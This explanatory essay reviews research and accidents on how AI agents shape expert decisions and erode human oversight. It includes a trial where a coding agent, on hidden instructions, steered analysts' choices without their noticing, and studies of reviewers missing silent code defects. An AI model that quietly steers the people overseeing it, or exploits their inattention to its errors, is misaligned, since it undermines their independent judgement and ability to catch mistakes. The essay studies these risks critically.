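Even a reviewer who finds every mistake may miss how much an agent has shaped the result. People usually assume that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) tested that assumption in a randomised trial with 50 analysts who practise causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of an action.

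Each analyst spent about an hour with Claude Code on data from a fictional farming cooperative. Some of its members had joined a paid advisory service, and the board had to decide whether to roll the service out to everyone or discontinue it. The board wanted it to raise productivity by about 3–4%, but hadn't defined productivity. The analysts had to make four choices:

- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or yield relative to operating costs
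- whether to compare farms' changes over time or compare their levels directly, with statistical adjustments
- whether to estimate the effect for the farms that had joined or for the whole membership
- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produce more.

Both options were defensible each time. But each choice could shift the estimate by several percentage points, enough to move it across the board's threshold, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese report on the trial.

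For each participant, coin flips decided which option the agent would favour on each of the four choices, and whether it would favour rolling out or discontinuing the service. Participants didn't know this. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue for its side honestly, without falsifying data, and to switch sides if the data clearly supported the other one (KIberblick, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, 2026).

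Across the four analytical choices, participants chose the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. If the choices were independent, about 55% of participants would have followed the agent on all four, compared with 6% by chance. The table shows the four effects the researchers preregistered. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the agent's side had no effect.

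| What the agent's side might change | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The option chosen on the four analytical choices | 72 points | below 0.001 |
| Whether participants abandoned a side they had already taken | 53 points | below 0.001 |
| Whether they recommended a policy that contradicted their own estimate | 23 points | 0.110 |
| Whether they recommended rolling out or discontinuing | 17 points | 0.069 |

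Participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. But on 77% of the choices, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position, and on 39% the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. Research experience, education and trust in AI made no reliable difference, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026).

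The agent's effect on the final recommendation was smaller and not statistically significant. This may be partly because each participant made four analytical choices but only one recommendation, so there was less data on recommendations. Participants had also just calculated an estimate, which limited what they could sensibly recommend, but the agent had helped to shape that estimate. In an exploratory analysis, the sides the agent had taken on the analytical choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

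When participants justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Alex Imas of Google DeepMind, quoted by 新智元, called this a classic case of subliminal manipulation. That seems too strong, since the agent argued openly and anyone could have argued back. Leaving the agent out also doesn't prove that participants had forgotten its part, because analysts who are asked why they chose a method will naturally give statistical reasons, whoever first suggested them.

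However, professionals do misjudge such influences. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with altered prices. The prices influenced both groups equally. The students admitted this, but the estate agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgement.

### Better analyses, and the trial's limits

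The analyses done with the agent were also much better. According to IT之家, 6% of them had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 55% of those done without AI, and the median time was 65 minutes instead of 90. However, the comparison group was only 11 analysts, who had chosen to work without AI. They may have differed from the others in skill or in how they like to work, which may explain some of the gap. But the gap is too large to ignore, and an organisation that banned agents to keep its analysts independent might well get more flawed analyses.

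The trial covered one task with synthetic data. The participants knew the methods but were new to agriculture, and almost a third had worked as analysts for two years or less. KIberblick also notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started.

The most important limitation is that the agent was instructed to take a side, and an ordinary agent might present both options more evenly. It wouldn't necessarily be neutral, though. Without those instructions, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* reports another experiment from 2026, which gave agents identical numbers with different descriptions of what the numbers were about. Agents most often reached a positive conclusion when the description matched the model's existing beliefs, and least often when it contradicted them.

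### When neither option is wrong

Neither option was wrong, so the 86% figure is not a rate of over-reliance, and nobody can calculate q1 or q0 for such choices. Herdagdelen and colleagues instead measured influence by comparing what people chose when the coin came up heads with what they chose when it came up tails.

Influence isn't necessarily harmful. An analyst with no opinion on how to weight the farms saves time by adopting a sensible suggestion, and arguably loses nothing. But the board hired her for her independent judgement, so it may have lost something. Suppose one defensible analysis puts the gain in productivity at 5% and another puts it at 2%. If the board sees only the first, it can check the report, find no errors, and roll out the service without knowing that the case for it depended on a choice the analyst barely considered.

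In *AI advice and expert judgment*, Turner (2026) writes that before he puts his name to an analysis, he wants to be able to explain why its choices fit the question and how the conclusion might change under the alternatives. This standard doesn't require a correct answer. An analyst who meets it may still choose whatever the agent suggested, but she can tell the board what the result depends on.

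### Silent defects in code

Programming allows a more direct test of reviewers, because the code either meets its requirements or doesn't. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people, most of whom rated their Python skills as intermediate, to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct on two of the tasks. On two others it failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained why. On the remaining two it passed the checks but contained a silent defect that broke one of the requirements. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions.

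Participants fixed the defect in 28 (39%) of the 71 silent-defect tasks with results. After 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect (4.30) than when they had not (4.12), so a manager who asked reviewers how sure they were would learn very little about whether they had fixed it.

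They hadn't been idle. The table shows how far the reviews got.

| Stage of the review | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond running the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. Most failures came early, when people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. In one task, for instance, the program had to total a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In five cases, participants produced output that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

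Successful reviews took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 for unsuccessful ones. They also included more time without typing, perhaps because people were reading or thinking. Software that measures attention by counting clicks and keystrokes could therefore wrongly rate successful reviewers as inattentive.

Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and in the second round they fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They ran extra checks about as often but targeted them better. This is more encouraging than most findings on feedback, although practice with the tasks may explain some of the improvement.

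The 39% is specific to these defects. Participants fixed 75% of the silent defects in one task and 8% in another, so a different selection could have produced a much higher or lower average. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that he would have checked more in more serious work. But the agent's first attempt was wrong on four of the six tasks, which should have made participants more suspicious than they would be of a reliable agent.

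### Out of the loop

People who only supervise a task lose track of it, and when the automation fails they are slow to take over. Engineers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. In a 1995 experiment, Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task to different degrees and then let the automation fail. People who had been relying on it understood the situation less well and took longer to decide what to do. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that these people had been receiving information passively instead of working with it.

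An operator who has lost track of a situation can recover within minutes if she has time to catch up. If she has also lost the skill to do the task, catching up won't be enough. The two problems can make each other worse over months or years. When the system works well, people have less reason to pay attention, so they do less of the work themselves. Without practice their skill declines, and they catch fewer of the system's errors. The system then appears more reliable, and they pay even less attention.

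*Looks Fine to Me* offers some evidence that success lowers attention. In interviews before the experiment, one user of AI tools said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." In the experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. If that pattern is real, a single success was enough to remove the extra attention that followed a visible failure, but the second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive.

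The study also found that more skilled programmers fixed more silent defects. Self-rated beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so practice at delegating doesn't seem to replace skill at the task itself. But skill isn't always protective. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used a computer aid.

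Ordinary performance figures may not reveal a loss of skill. Suppose a system is right on 95% of cases and its user accepts every answer. Over two years, her unaided accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, but her recorded accuracy stays at 95%. If the system then goes offline for 1,000 cases, she will make 300 errors instead of the 200 she would have made two years earlier.

### The colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. One aim is to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the live video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. Doctors there then performed some examinations with it and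 some without. The researchers compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before they had the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the two groups of patients were alike, the doctors missed adenomas in roughly one in five of the patients in whom they would previously have found one.

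The study was observational, and although the researchers adjusted for differences such as age and sex, anything else that changed between the two periods could have contributed to the result. Critics pointed to the workload, which rose from 795 colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those done with AI. The doctors may simply have been more tired.

The examinations with AI add to this doubt. Doctors using AI found adenomas in about 25% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier, although randomised trials have generally found that such software raises detection. Either the doctors' own ability had fallen by more than the software could make up, or the patients or working conditions had changed.

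Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over 2,000 procedures. The doctors may instead have become used to waiting for a mark on the screen and searched less carefully when none could appear. That would be just as bad for patients, but the habit might disappear after a few weeks without the software, while a lost skill would take retraining. The study didn't follow the doctors long enough to show which had happened.

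### Learning a skill with AI

Later randomised experiments mostly concern people who are still learning. In an Anthropic study by Shen and Tamkin, 52 developers worked with a Python library that was new to them, with or without an AI assistant, and then took a quiz. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. Dobler (2026), in *Schwächt KI die Coding-Skills?*, reports that developers with AI help understood their code 17% less well, but the gap was 17 percentage points. The developers took the quiz immediately after the task, so the study doesn't establish whether the difference would last, but those who had the assistant would have been less prepared to review an agent's code for that library the next day.

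*AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026) discusses a much larger trial, in which researchers gave some sections of American university courses access to an AI tutor. In comparisons between sections of the same course, covering 2,379 students, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation in the online course system by 0.90. The researchers suggest that the tutor displaced the activities through which students would otherwise have learned. Students using a tutor are in a different position from experts whose work is done by an agent, but in both cases the problem comes from practising less.

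The evidence that AI can keep people from acquiring a skill is therefore stronger than the evidence that it erodes skills they already have. For reviewing agents, failure to acquire the skill could also be the more serious problem in the long run. Today's senior programmers learned by writing code themselves, but their successors may be reviewing agents' code before they have written much of their own.

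### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Developers and regulators rely on human oversight to make agents safe. Mitchell and colleagues argue that effective oversight requires attention, critical thinking and knowledge of the field, and that prolonged use of AI weakens all three. They summarize this as "oversight degrades the overseer". In their view, telling users to double-check doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves users responsible without preserving their ability to check. They want developers and employers to take the reviewer's needs as seriously as the agent's abilities.

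They also describe how poor oversight could make the agents worse. Developers commonly train models on human feedback. If people approve actions without reading them, and developers use those approvals in training, the next model may learn to work carelessly.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper, and its evidence is uneven. Research on older forms of automation supports its claim that passive supervisors lose awareness. Its claim of lasting damage to people's thinking relies more on self-reports and early findings, such as a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Nobody has yet followed professional users of agents for years and repeatedly tested their unaided skill.

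People give up skills all the time and are often better off. Few programmers can still write the machine code that their compilers produce, and software is no worse for it. Dissanayake and colleagues agree that delegating routine work can be appropriate, and one of the people they interviewed said that those who avoid AI tools will fall behind. If a system does a task reliably and someone else can take over when it fails, keeping everyone in practice may not be worth the effort.

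But compilers are far more predictable than AI agents, and programmers can judge the finished program without reading the machine code. The reply is weaker when checking the work takes the same skill as doing it. For example, a doctor who can no longer search the bowel well on her own can't catch the growths that the software misses.

Programming lies somewhere in between. Of the 28 silent defects that participants fixed, 26 were found because someone tested a risk specific to the task. Such a test requires knowing what the program is supposed to do, and a person might retain that knowledge even if she seldom wrote code. Anthropic likewise concluded, from an analysis of how people use Claude Code, that the agent does more good work for people who understand the field they are working in. But better programmers also fixed more defects, and the experiment can't separate the effect of understanding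 the requirements from that of being able to write and read code. Until someone separates the two, a company that lets its programmers stop writing code can't be sure they will still be able to review it.

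## Accidents in air defence, automated driving and military targeting

In real accidents, opacity, brittleness and misplaced reliance occur alongside ordinary failures, such as missing communications equipment or an out-of-date database, and investigators have to separate their effects afterwards. They cannot choose the errors or control what people see, as researchers can in an experiment.

### Patriot missiles in Iraq, 2003

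Patriot, an American air defence system, tracks flying objects by radar. Its software labels each one by comparing its speed, height and path with definitions that engineers wrote by hand, so in 2003 this was rule-based automation rather than machine learning. The crew were still in much the same position as users of a modern classifier, with a label and little time to check it.

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both airmen. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary, the soldiers were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no answer. With about a minute to decide, they fired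 in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

According to the inquiry, the software's definition of an anti-radiation missile was too broad, because it covered the many types in use around the world. If the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would probably have changed and the software would have relabelled it. But the army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and their practice had focused on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms.

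Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had labelled a ballistic missile. There may have been no decision to fire. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the order was only to ready the launchers. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once they were ready.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's record and counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles, all successful or probably successful. Over the same period, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. The board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation, with crews trained to trust the software, was designed for heavy missile attacks and didn't suit skies with many friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control.

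At that ratio, even a tiny error rate matters. Suppose the software mislabels one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile. Over 41,000 flights it would raise about four false alarms, compared with nine true ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. Nuclear warning systems, covered in the next section, have the same problem, and the attacks they are built to detect are even rarer.

The overly broad definition was a brittle rule that failed in conditions its designers hadn't planned for. The display was opaque about how closely a track fit the definition, because it showed the same symbol for a close match and a marginal one. Firing because of that symbol was misplaced reliance, although the crew were acting as they had been trained.

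The accident also had causes other than opacity, brittleness and miscalibrated reliance. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and the battery lacked some of the codes for recognising friendly aircraft. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see their headquarters' wider picture of the airspace.

### Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018

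On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's automated driving system was on a test run in Tempe, Arizona, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg at 39 miles per hour as she pushed a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing. The table is based on the reconstruction in the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report.

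| Seconds before impact | The software's label for Herzberg | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Detected her by radar |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | Predicted no movement, or movement along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Treated her as stationary, then as moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Planned to steer around her |
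| 1.2 | Bicycle | Identified an emergency and held back its response for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and began to slow gently |

Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It tracked Herzberg for more than four seconds before predicting that she would be in the car's way. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

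Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would slow gently and alert the operator.

By a rough calculation, the software's changing labels left the car too little distance to stop. At 43 miles per hour, or about 19 metres per second, the car needed about 26 metres to stop under the hardest braking Uber's system allowed, 7 metres per second squared. It was about 50 metres from Herzberg when the software first classified her as a bicycle, but only 23 metres away when the software detected an emergency. Full braking at that moment would still have cut the impact speed to about 15 miles per hour, ignoring the time brakes take to reach full force.

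The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before. The board named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Her inattention was not unusual; *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, 2023) cites studies in which drivers paid much less attention once Tesla's Autopilot was on.

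The board also held Uber responsible for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators inadequately and doing too little about their complacency. Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, and managers rarely checked what the remaining operator was doing. The company had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash with that braking on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17.

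The labels kept changing because the software was brittle and handled a person pushing a bicycle across an open road badly. Opacity mattered less, because although the operator had no sign that the labels were changing, she didn't need one to watch the road. Reliance was misplaced in both directions, since the operator relied on the car to detect hazards and Uber's engineers relied on the operator during the second when the system delayed braking.

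Uber's staffing and its decision to disable the Volvo's automatic braking were management failures that could occur with any technology. The board also listed as contributing factors Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated-vehicle tests.

### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Earlier counts were higher, and Iranian state media reported 182 deaths. In late November the Pentagon still hadn't released its investigation, so most of what is known about the decision comes from officials who spoke anonymously to reporters. Satellite images show how the site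 had changed.

The school building had once stood inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis that found the school was walled off from the compound between 2013 and 2016. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017. In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main military database, which still listed the site as military, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026).

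A preliminary military inquiry in March concluded that the United States was responsible. TRT World's *'One of the most devastating military errors'* relays a New York Times report that investigators believed officers at US Central Command had produced the coordinates from outdated data. This is the best-supported part of the account, and it does not depend on AI having been involved.

The campaign did use AI heavily. Its main tool was the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports and helps staff choose targets and weapons. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to apply AI to military intelligence. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets that day. But The New York Times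 (2026) says that Claude helps identify points of interest and doesn't directly create targets.

There are three accounts of what went wrong in the review of the Minab target. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited sources who blamed human analysts. The compound was probably on a list the military had built up over decades, whereas AI mostly helped to find unknown or moving targets. Human reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the last day or two before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they could have asked for a computer comparison of old and new images, but it's unclear whether anyone did.

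In July, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly prompted staff to re-verify old intelligence and that staff had ignored the prompts for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators blamed flawed intelligence, old imagery and over-reliance on AI for a strike on an Iranian school. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about a target. Palantir replied that it wasn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike (Erfan, 2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*). Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence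 behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers missed.

CNN's and Bloomberg's accounts describe opposite mistakes. One is dismissing a correct prompt, which is under-reliance, and the other is treating the absence of a warning as an all-clear, which is an error of omission. Both could have happened, because software can warn that a file is old without detecting that the building has become a school. But the two mistakes need different remedies, and only the unpublished report could show how much each contributed.

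AI's role in the strike is therefore unproven, and no published finding shows that an AI system selected the school. The strongest claim against AI is that staff relied on Maven for a check it didn't perform. This claim comes from officials describing a report that nobody outside the government has been able to examine. If the officials are right, the staff's reliance was misplaced, and opacity contributed to it because the staff apparently couldn't tell which checks the software had made.

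There is no evidence of brittleness in this case. Maven's image recognition is brittle, but nobody has shown that it played any part in choosing a fixed building from an old list. According to Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather, though these figures come from a 2024 report.

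Several causes had little to do with AI. The database was wrong, and the analyst's correction never reached it. The Pentagon had also cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, according to Erfan's summary of the Bloomberg investigation. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian harm official reviewed the Minab site. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It said the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence", as Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) reports. The US State Department said the mission's report was not credible.

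The pace of the campaign made each of these failures harder to catch. If re-checking a target takes half an hour, re-checking 1,000 targets takes 500 hours, or about 21 people working around the clock for a day. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of targeting decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

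### Project Maven in Somalia, 2017–2019

In November 2026 The Intercept and Airwars, a group that monitors civilian deaths from air strikes, published a joint investigation into the early use of Maven. The Airwars version, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), relies on the journalist Katrina Manson's reporting that Maven's image recognition reached a US base in Somalia in December 2017. Airwars had been tracking alleged American strikes there since 2007, so the investigation could compare the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts, from which the last row of the table is calculated.

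| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The larger number of strikes accounts for nearly two-thirds of the 54 additional deaths. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but the earlier period had so few strikes that the difference could be due to chance.

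The rules for strikes changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. His administration also let officers further down the chain of command approve strikes. Either change could have increased civilian deaths without any AI. Better reporting could also have raised the count of deaths, even if the true number had stayed the same.

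Maven may still have contributed. The military wanted it to find more targets faster, and a tool that succeeds at this can increase total deaths even if each strike is as accurate as before. To estimate its effect, researchers would need to compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes in the same period that didn't, but the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used it. The Intercept acknowledges this problem and the other possible causes. It also says there is no evidence that Maven made strikes more accurate or less harmful.

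Early Maven models were brittle. According to Manson's book, their accuracy fell below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and sometimes below 10%. But developers had first trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so distribution shift should have been less of a problem in Somalia than elsewhere. It isn't known how much operators trusted the detections, so this case offers no evidence about misplaced reliance.

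A strike in Syria shows how a correct detection can contribute to a harmful decision. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts that during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. He said they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. If his account is true, the error was to treat a correctly detected vehicle as a threat.

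The Intercept's article on Maven includes no response from the Pentagon, according to Bot Mutiny. A Palantir spokesperson said Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war. The military has long counted far fewer civilian deaths in Somalia than outside groups have. US Africa Command, which runs operations there, announced in April 2018 that a strike near El Buur had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later, it admitted that the dead included a woman and a child, The Intercept (2019) reported. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that American forces have killed 91 to 167 civilians there since 2007, while the military has confirmed five.

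### What accident reports can and can't show

An accident report can show that a particular chain of failures is possible, and sometimes how it unfolded. The Tempe investigators could reconstruct the crash to within a tenth of a second because the car had recorded data. No outside investigator has had comparable records for Minab or Somalia.

Accident reports can't show how common a failure is, because nobody investigates the occasions when things went well. Christianson and colleagues write that, according to research, operators failed to monitor the system effectively in all automated vehicle accidents. Almost any collection of accidents would show this pattern, because an operator who is watching and brakes in time usually avoids an accident. To measure the danger of inattention, researchers would also need to know how often inattentive operators finish a trip safely.

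The same gap affects judgements about targeting. Experts told Albergotti that the military would have removed the Minab site from its target list if anyone had identified it as a school. Reviewers may have removed other schools and hospitals, with or without help from software, but there is no public count. Without one, we can't tell whether Minab was a rare failure or a sign that the process is unreliable.

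Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who know how an event turned out judge that outcome to have been more likely than people who don't know it do. An analyst's note about a play area is alarming to anyone who has heard about Minab, but a busy officer reading it in February might have seen it as one of many notes about building work.

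Suppose, hypothetically, that 300 of the 1,000 targets carried a prompt to re-verify old intelligence, and that only one of the 300 had become a school. Ignoring a prompt would nearly always have done no harm, so reviewers would have learned that prompts don't matter. Ignoring them would still have been a bad decision, because checking all 300, at half an hour each, would have taken 150 hours and prevented more than 150 deaths. A fair judgement has to rest on this kind of comparison, using what people could have known at the time, rather than on how obvious the one fatal prompt looks now.

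Databases of AI incidents are another problem because they depend on early press reports. By mid-March, OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident monitor, stated as fact that Maven's recommendations had contributed to the Minab strike. The entry in AI Incident Database's *Palantir* more carefully describes the system as "reportedly implicated". A researcher who only counted entries would record both as AI accidents.

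Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a human or a machine decides. The public now has less information for checking US strikes in Somalia. Africa Command stopped releasing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, according to DeCamp (2026), in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*. By its own count, the command had carried out at least 104 strikes there in 2026 by the end of November.

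## How errors in joint decisions could become catastrophic

Most of the accidents in the previous section killed people in one place on one day. Similar errors could do far more harm if thousands of people made them at once, if one error started a nuclear war, or if developers missed them while training a model that millions of people then used. No joint human-AI decision has yet caused a catastrophe in any of these ways, so the argument for each relies on premises, some of which have much better support than others.

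### Many people relying on the same model

Organisations ask several people to review important decisions because they are unlikely to all make the same mistake. That protection weakens if the reviewers all use the same AI. In the invented example below, each of three reviewers is wrong on 8% of cases. In the middle column, their errors are independent. In the right-hand column, all three use an AI that is wrong on 10% of cases. Each reviewer follows the AI on 80% of the cases it gets wrong and is right on all other cases.

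| | Independent errors | Same AI |
|---|---|---|
| A given reviewer is wrong | 8% | 8% |
| At least two of the three are wrong | 1.8% | 9.0% |
| All three are wrong | 0.05% | 5.1% |

The last row gives the probability that all three reviewers fail together, which is 0.08³ if their errors are independent and 0.1 × 0.8³, a hundred times higher, if they share an AI. A majority vote normally protects against individual mistakes, but with the shared AI its error rate is slightly higher than a single reviewer's. An auditor who checked each reviewer separately would not notice the problem, because each reviewer's accuracy is the same in both cases.

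Shared errors can become catastrophic only if the harm also grows when errors coincide, which isn't always the case. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, give the example of two judgements that are each wrong 20% of the time. If harm occurs only when both are wrong, sharing errors completely raises the risk from 4% to 20%. If one wrong judgement is enough, sharing errors lowers the risk from 36% to 20%. If 100 hospitals each give one patient the wrong dose, the total harm is the same whether or not they made the mistake for the same reason. But if 100 banks sell the same asset because the same model recommended it, the price may collapse and hurt them all.

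### Whether different models make different mistakes

An organisation might try to protect itself by using models from several companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this would help by comparing the answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set and 42% on the second, compared with 33% and 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

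The team also simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been unrelated, only 0.3% would have got none. Some of the 20% may have been unsuitable applicants whom any competent set of employers would have rejected.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The estimate depends on how strongly the models' errors correlate:

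effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. By the same measure, human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, depending on the dataset. All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of items, and even when they agreed unanimously they were wrong 9% of the time. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best single member on 71.8%. But Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

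Using a better model doesn't necessarily prevent shared errors. Beaumaster and Schrater had three copies of the same language model interpret a teammate's behaviour in cooperative tasks. With GPT-5.4-mini, each copy misread the teammate 32% of the time, and all three did so together 16% of the time. With the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 11% and 9%. The stronger model made fewer errors, but when one of its copies was wrong, the other two were also wrong about four-fifths of the time, up from about half.

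Models may make the same errors partly because some questions are hard, just as two students who have never met will fail the same difficult exam questions. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the data that Kim's team used and allowed for the difficulty of each question. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed less than expected. But the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, this method will classify the questions it affects as hard and find no excess agreement. Jo and colleagues therefore couldn't tell whether the models failed together because the questions were hard or because they shared a blind spot.

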